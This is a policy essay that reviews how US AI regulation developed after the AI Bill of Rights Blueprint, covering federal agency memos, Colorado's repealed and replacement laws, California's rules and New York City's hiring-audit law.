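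Europe has since gone further by including a right to explanation in the AI Act. The first draft had no such right, as AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, points out. Under the final version, according to the European Commission's *Article 86*, people can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers most high-risk uses, and applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation has to be good enough for someone to challenge the decision. AlgoSoc is less sure how much the article adds for people who already have a right to explanation under the GDPR.

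The paper doesn't mention that American credit applicants had enforceable rights of this sort before the Blueprint. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy itself cited federal laws that require lenders, in certain circumstances, to tell people why they were refused. It also quoted the consumer finance regulator's view that a lender can't escape this duty by using an algorithm it doesn't understand. So the person whom the online lender rejected using its model could demand reasons without the Blueprint. If the Blueprint's principle were binding, it would add more for a job applicant who never learns that software moved their application to the bottom of the pile.

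Hine and Floridi objected mainly to a stricter passage about settings where the consequences are high or people expect extensive oversight, such as criminal justice. There, the office wanted a system's "full behavior" to be explainable in advance and said that "only fully transparent models should be used". Hine and Floridi found the term "fully transparent" unclear. They argued that many machine learning algorithms are inherently inscrutable, and that the rule "risks precluding any possible benefits" from AI in criminal justice. The EU draft required only that users could interpret a system's output and use it appropriately.

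The phrase is clearer than the 2023 paper suggests. In its guidance on sensitive domains, the office described fully transparent models as ones "where the model itself can be understood by people needing to directly examine it". The team probably chose those words carefully, since Brookings (2022) introduced Sorelle Friedler, who led the White House policy work that included the Blueprint, as a researcher on fair and interpretable machine learning with applications in criminal justice.

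Such models can be useful. In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued, in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, that explaining an opaque model's decisions afterwards is a poor substitute for using an interpretable one. The explanations approximate what the opaque model did, so they are sometimes wrong, and the defendant can't tell when. She also argued that simple models often match opaque ones when the data are a table of meaningful facts, such as age and number of convictions. One model she discussed has three rules. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anybody with more than three. It was about as accurate as COMPAS on data from Florida.

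Later evidence supports her on this kind of prediction. In 2022 Caroline Wang, Bin Han, Bhrij Patel and Rudin compared models on criminal records from Florida and Kentucky. Several interpretable models predicted reoffending as well as the opaque ones, and better than COMPAS. The models did not transfer well between the two states, which is a reason to want models that local officials can read.

A readable model can still be unfair. The one-sentence model counts being a young man against a defendant, and the Blueprint advises against using demographic traits directly. But a judge or defence lawyer can see at once that the model uses age and sex, and can argue about it.

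The objection is stronger for images, speech or thousands of pages of text, where simple models generally do much worse. A defence lawyer might use a language model to search a huge case file for evidence that helps the client. Although nobody can fully explain the model in advance, the lawyer can read the page it found. A prediction that a defendant will reoffend can't be checked that way. A better rule would require transparent models for scoring people and allow opaque ones for finding evidence that a human can verify.

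### Audits, innovation and the environment

Hine and Floridi doubted whether anybody could build an auditing regime on the Blueprint. This is their least convincing criticism. The office wanted independent evaluators, including outside auditors and journalists, to have access to systems and samples of the data, and said companies should not be able to revoke this access without a reasonable and verified justification. It also wanted regular reports with error rates for each demographic group, written in plain language and in machine-readable form. In some ways this is more demanding than the European proposal, which relied mostly on self-assessment. An auditor would still lack a legal right of access and a threshold for failing the system.

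Hine and Floridi don't mention that the Blueprint contains the benchmark that Mökander and colleagues thought they had found in the Algorithmic Accountability Act. Under the Blueprint, developers should compare a new system with the existing process, and launch it or keep it in use only if it performs at least as well as humans. The online lender would have to estimate how often its loan officers wrongly rejected people, not just describe how they worked.

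The 2023 paper is right that the Blueprint has no regulatory sandboxes (supervised trials under relaxed rules) and no new support for small firms, both of which the EU proposed. This may not be a fault, since a document about protecting the public doesn't need an industrial policy. The White House office that wrote the Blueprint also argued that strong safety rules can encourage innovation, citing car regulation. The paper itself describes the Blueprint as a set of guardrails for innovation.

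Hine and Floridi wrote that the Blueprint made "no mention" of the environment. Its appendix does list algorithms that control industrial emissions and environmental impact, because such systems affect the safety of communities. But Hine and Floridi were worried about the environmental impact of AI itself. Their wording is too broad, but their criticism is still valid because the Blueprint doesn't expect developers to measure the electricity a model uses.

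### Must a bill of rights be enforceable?

Hine and Floridi end the paper by arguing that a bill of rights guarantees rights to particular people, so "it must, by definition, be enforceable". They add that the original Bill of Rights did not begin as a "blueprint", and that the new one needs "teeth" to do the same job for the era of AI.

The history is less helpful than they suggest. Congress proposed the original Bill of Rights in 1789, but it had no legal force until the states ratified it in 1791, and even then it restrained only the federal government. Courts later applied most of it to the states, but it generally does not restrain private companies. If the Blueprint's five principles had become constitutional amendments of the same kind, they would have bound a welfare office but not the online lender.

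Americans got most of their rights against private lenders, landlords and employers from ordinary statutes, such as the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974. The 2023 paper is therefore right that the private sector needs legislation, but the constitutional analogy is a reason to seek laws from Congress rather than a grander declaration. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy also said that some protections in the AI Bill of Rights would need new laws, although it took no position on any pending bill.

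Haven was content to judge the document as a "national values statement", the office's own term for it. She thought a framework based on rights had firmer roots in American law than one based on looser ideas such as trust or ethics. She also valued the distinction between telling people that a system exists and giving them a way to seek redress. Like Hine and Floridi, she ultimately wanted enforceable law, and she disagreed with them mainly about how much credit a first step deserves. The length of the legal disclaimer also made her suspect that the office had negotiated the text line by line with agencies that wanted fewer limits. If she was right, those agencies would presumably have fought much harder over a binding version.

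## Were the papers right about what would become law?

The papers were mostly right. Congress passed neither the bill nor the federal privacy act that Hine and Floridi hoped for. The Blueprint shaped the rules for federal agencies until a new administration removed several of its safeguards. States have written binding law, but Colorado, the main example, cut its law back before any company had to obey it.

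### Congress and the FTC

In August 2022 Mökander and colleagues thought the bill was unlikely to advance. Congress had stalled on American counterparts to two EU laws, the Digital Markets Act and the GDPR, and had passed only two technology laws in 25 years. The parties also wanted different things, with Republicans complaining about discrimination against conservatives on social media and Democrats about misinformation. Finally, the share of Americans who supported more regulation of major technology companies had fallen from 56% in April 2021 to 44% in May 2022.

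The papers were right to doubt that the bill would become law, but the poll they cited was their weakest evidence. It asked about big technology companies, not about lenders or employers that use software to make decisions. The list of sponsors was better evidence, because none of the fifty was a Republican and most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate.

Senator Wyden reintroduced the bill in September 2023. The U.S. Senate's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2023* (2023) lists eleven co-sponsors, again all Democrats, and the bill expired when that Congress ended. Wyden introduced the current version, S. 2164, in June 2025, and Representative Clarke introduced its House counterpart, H.R. 5511, that September. Both went to committee. The bill will expire again unless both chambers pass it before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

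The sponsors did not fix what the 2022 paper had criticised. The 2023 version has the same size thresholds and still covers only companies under the FTC's jurisdiction. Under the U.S. Senate's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* (2025), companies would still have to consult affected groups only "to the extent possible", and the same words qualify the whole list of assessment duties. A lender would describe for itself "what is deemed successful performance", so it could still leave loan size out of its metrics, and it would compare groups only where it has the data. Perhaps the sponsors saw little point in redrafting a bill that wasn't moving.

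Even if Congress had passed the bill on the day Wyden introduced it, the online lender might have had no duties until mid-2029. The FTC would have had two years to write the regulations, which would have taken effect two years later.

Mökander and colleagues thought the remaining route was executive action by the FTC's Democratic majority, although they expected the agency to concentrate on antitrust and privacy. A week before their paper appeared, the FTC asked for public comment on possible rules about "commercial surveillance". The request included questions about automated decisions and discrimination, but the FTC never proposed a rule.

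The Federal Trade Commission did more through individual cases. In December 2023 it announced a settlement banning the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years, because the company's system had wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters. A case like that can stop one company after the harm is done, but it doesn't require a lender to test its credit model beforehand.

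The privacy bill, the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, came closer to becoming law. It would have required large data holders to assess the impact of some algorithms, and it cleared a House committee by 53 votes to 2 in July 2022 but never reached a vote of the full House. Partisan division can't fully explain the failure of a bill with that much support in committee. One serious obstacle was that Californian Democrats didn't want a federal law to override their state's stronger protections. A successor, the American Privacy Rights Act, stalled in June 2024 when the same committee cancelled its vote.

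### Federal agencies

Hine and Floridi expected the Blueprint to have some effect inside the federal government, but they doubted that departments would follow through, because two had already missed deadlines for related reports. For about a year, the effect was larger than they had predicted.

In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required the White House budget office to set minimum practices for government AI that affects people's rights or safety. The order names the Blueprint and a risk management framework by the National Institute of Standards and Technology as the sources for a list of these practices, which makes it the clearest case of the Blueprint's influence. The list includes public consultation, notice, measures against discrimination, and human consideration of adverse decisions.

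The budget office turned the list into requirements in March 2024, in memo M-24-10. Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to bring their systems into compliance or stop using any system that did not comply, unless they obtained an extension or waiver. The office presumed that some police uses, such as facial recognition, affect people's rights, so federal law enforcement agencies had duties that the Blueprint's disclaimer had spared them.

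President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The memo lasted until April, when the budget office replaced it with M-25-21, so its minimum practices were mandatory for only about four months. The new memo kept more than one might expect. For "high-impact" AI, agencies still had to provide:

- testing before deployment
- an impact assessment, including a check on data quality
- continued monitoring
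- trained staff and human oversight
- consultation with users and the public, where appropriate
- human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate

The budget office dropped the separate duty to find and reduce discrimination, though impact assessments still had to consider civil rights. It also dropped the duty to notify people whom a decision had harmed, and the option to choose a human instead where practicable.

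Suppose a federal benefits agency uses software to flag suspicious disability claims, and it refuses a woman's claim after the software wrongly flags it. Under the 2024 memo, the agency would generally have had to tell her that AI played a part in the refusal. Under the 2025 memo, she can still ask for a human review, but the agency doesn't have to tell her that AI was involved. The surviving safeguards, such as testing and monitoring, are also the more ordinary ones. They are good engineering, and agencies might well have adopted them without the Blueprint.

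### Colorado

The third way forward in the 2023 paper was state legislation. California's legislature endorsed the Blueprint's principles in a 2023 resolution, SCR 17, which was non-binding like the Blueprint itself, while Colorado passed a law.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) regulated AI in "consequential decisions". It defined these as decisions with a "material legal or similarly significant effect" on whether someone gets such things as a job, a loan, housing or health care, or on the cost or terms. The definition is very close to the federal bill's definition of a critical decision. But European and state privacy laws contain similar phrases, so the resemblance doesn't show that Colorado borrowed from the bill, let alone from the Blueprint.

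Under the 2024 act, the online lender would have had to take reasonable care to protect applicants from algorithmic discrimination. It would also have had to run a risk management programme and assess the model's impact every year and within 90 days of a substantial modification. A rejected applicant would have received the reasons and a chance to correct wrong data and appeal. The act went beyond the Algorithmic Accountability Act in one respect, by adding a general duty of care to the lender's duty to study its model.

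None of this happened. The law was due to start on 1 February 2026, but in August 2025, after failing to agree on a rewrite, legislators moved the date to 30 June 2026, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Colorado AI Law Delay Keeps Employers Guessing What's Ahead* (2025). The bill that delayed the law was titled "Increase Transparency for Algorithmic Systems", according to the Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 25B-004* (2025).

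In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued, arguing that the law violated the First Amendment. Accounts differ on what stopped enforcement. Scace (2026), in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, reported that a federal court blocked it with a temporary restraining order on 27 April. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler emphasised that Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, had committed not to enforce the law that summer while its replacement was pending.

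According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), legislators introduced the replacement on 1 May 2026 and the governor signed it on 14 May. The final votes were 34 to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House. The 2024 act had passed its first committee 3 to 2, along party lines. Legislators reached near-unanimity only after removing the duty of care, the risk management programme and the annual impact assessments. This fits the 2022 paper's pessimism about partisan division, but it also suggests that Republicans objected to some duties much more than to others.

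From 1 January 2027, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) will require the lender to tell applicants that it uses automated technology in its decisions. Within 30 days of a refusal, the lender must describe the decision and the model's role in plain language. The applicant can then correct a wrong income figure, though not the score itself, and ask for a human review.

The reviewer must be trained, consider the underlying evidence, have the authority to overturn the decision, and not default to the model's output. This is a good definition, and it covers much of the Blueprint's fifth principle. But the lender has to offer a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", the kind of phrase Mökander and colleagues complained about in the federal bill.

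The software firm will have to document the model's intended uses, the categories of its training data and its known limitations. Neither company will have to test whether the model rejects too many creditworthy older applicants. Other laws against discrimination still apply, but the impact assessment, the central idea of the Algorithmic Accountability Act, is no longer required.

Mökander and colleagues got two things they wanted, though nothing indicates that their paper was the reason. Colorado replaced "artificial intelligence system" with "automated decision-making technology", so the new law covers the lender's hand-written points formula. The old definition, like the EU's, required a system that "infers". The new law also has no size threshold, so it covers the lender with $40 million in receipts that would escape the federal bill. It includes decisions about public benefits, but it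 regulates any "person doing business in Colorado", which may not include a state agency.

California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explained in *A view from DC* that they apply only if a company uses the technology to make a significant decision without human involvement. If a loan officer understands the score, considers the other information and can overrule the model, California's rules don't cover the lender, but Colorado's still may. Where California's rules apply, they generally go further than Colorado's, because the company has to offer either an opt-out or an appeal to a human who can reverse the decision. Hine and Floridi had hoped for state legislation "on the level of" the California Consumer Privacy Act, and California's rules are regulations under that act.

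Their other model was Illinois's biometric privacy law, under which Facebook paid $650 million to settle a lawsuit (the 2023 paper gives $550 million, the amount of an earlier deal). That law is a strong deterrent because the people affected can sue. Colorado's new act gives people no such right, and only the attorney general can enforce its disclosure and review duties. Until 2030, a company must first get 60 days to fix a violation, if a fix is possible.

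Weiser's department published revised draft rules on 6 October 2026. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026), Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, noted that the attorney general planned to focus on "egregious and intentional violations". He complained that this plan would not bind future enforcement decisions. His worry is reasonable, since Weiser leaves office in January 2027. Crenshaw wanted at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties. The privacy group EPIC and two other advocacy groups asked for stronger rules.

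### Washington against the states

Neither paper predicted that the federal government would try to stop the states from acting. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on most state regulation of AI. The Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to 1. In December President Trump signed an executive order that singled out Colorado's 2024 act, claiming it might force AI models to "produce false results" to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. He ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" laws.

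An executive order can't repeal a state law, but five months after Trump's order Colorado repealed the provisions on algorithmic discrimination that he had attacked. The lawsuit and two years of business lobbying had also put pressure on the state, so it is hard to say how much the order contributed. In late November 2026 Zweifel-Keegan was still telling companies to expect both states' rules on 1 January.

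### Did the EU's rules spread?

Mökander and colleagues thought the EU's AI Act might have a "Brussels effect", in which multinational companies follow European rules everywhere because one set of practices is easier to manage than several. They thought the American bill, if it ever passed, would have little influence abroad.

It is too early to judge how companies will behave, because the EU Act's high-risk duties don't apply yet, but legislators elsewhere have already acted. Colorado's 2024 act borrowed the EU's category of "high-risk" systems. It also exempted some software that looks for "deviations from prior decision-making patterns", a phrase that appears in the EU Act's list of exemptions. The phrase is too odd for two legislatures to have invented separately, so Colorado's drafters probably took it from Europe, directly or through another state's bill. South Korea also passed a general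 AI law in December 2024, with extra duties for "high-impact" systems.

Europe's influence in Colorado didn't last. Legislators dropped the "high-risk" category in 2026, a few months before the EU postponed its own high-risk duties. The 2022 paper was right that Europe would have more influence than Washington, but legislators found the EU's wording much easier to copy than to put into force.

### Is a binding law enough?

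Hine and Floridi predicted that companies would probably ignore the Blueprint without legislation. This is hard to test directly, because a company that checks its model for bias does not have to say why. New York City offers a related test of how much companies do when the law is binding.

The city's Local Law 144, enacted in 2021 and in effect since 2023, covers automated tools that employers use in hiring and promotion. Employers must have each tool independently audited for race and sex bias every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates that they use the tool. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the city largely let auditors decide how to gain access to an algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Employers can also leave some historical data out of an audit if they disclose the choice.

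For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators look for the required documents from 391 employers, as a job applicant might. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices from 13 (about 3%).

Only 18 of the 391 employers published an audit, but that doesn't prove the others broke the law. The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human discretion, and each employer judges for itself whether its tool does. If those 18 were the only employers using a covered tool, all of them published the required audit. If 200 employers used one, 91% of them failed to publish. Outsiders can't tell these cases apart, which is what the researchers meant by "null compliance".

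Employers' discretion might also explain why nearly all of the published audits passed the four-fifths test, because an employer with a bad result has a good reason to decide that the law never covered its tool.

Later evidence suggests that at least some of the silence was non-compliance. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported on the city agency that enforces the law. The agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations.

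So few New York employers published anything under threat of a fine that Hine and Floridi were probably right to doubt many would follow the Blueprint voluntarily. But New York's experience also counts against their remedy, because a fully enforceable law can still let companies decide whether it applies to them.

Colorado could repeat this mistake. Its law covers a tool only if the output "materially influences" a decision, and the lender might insist that its officers treat the score as a minor factor. The draft rules include a presumption about when a tool has that influence, which would make the excuse harder to use. The Chamber of Commerce has asked the state to narrow the presumption.
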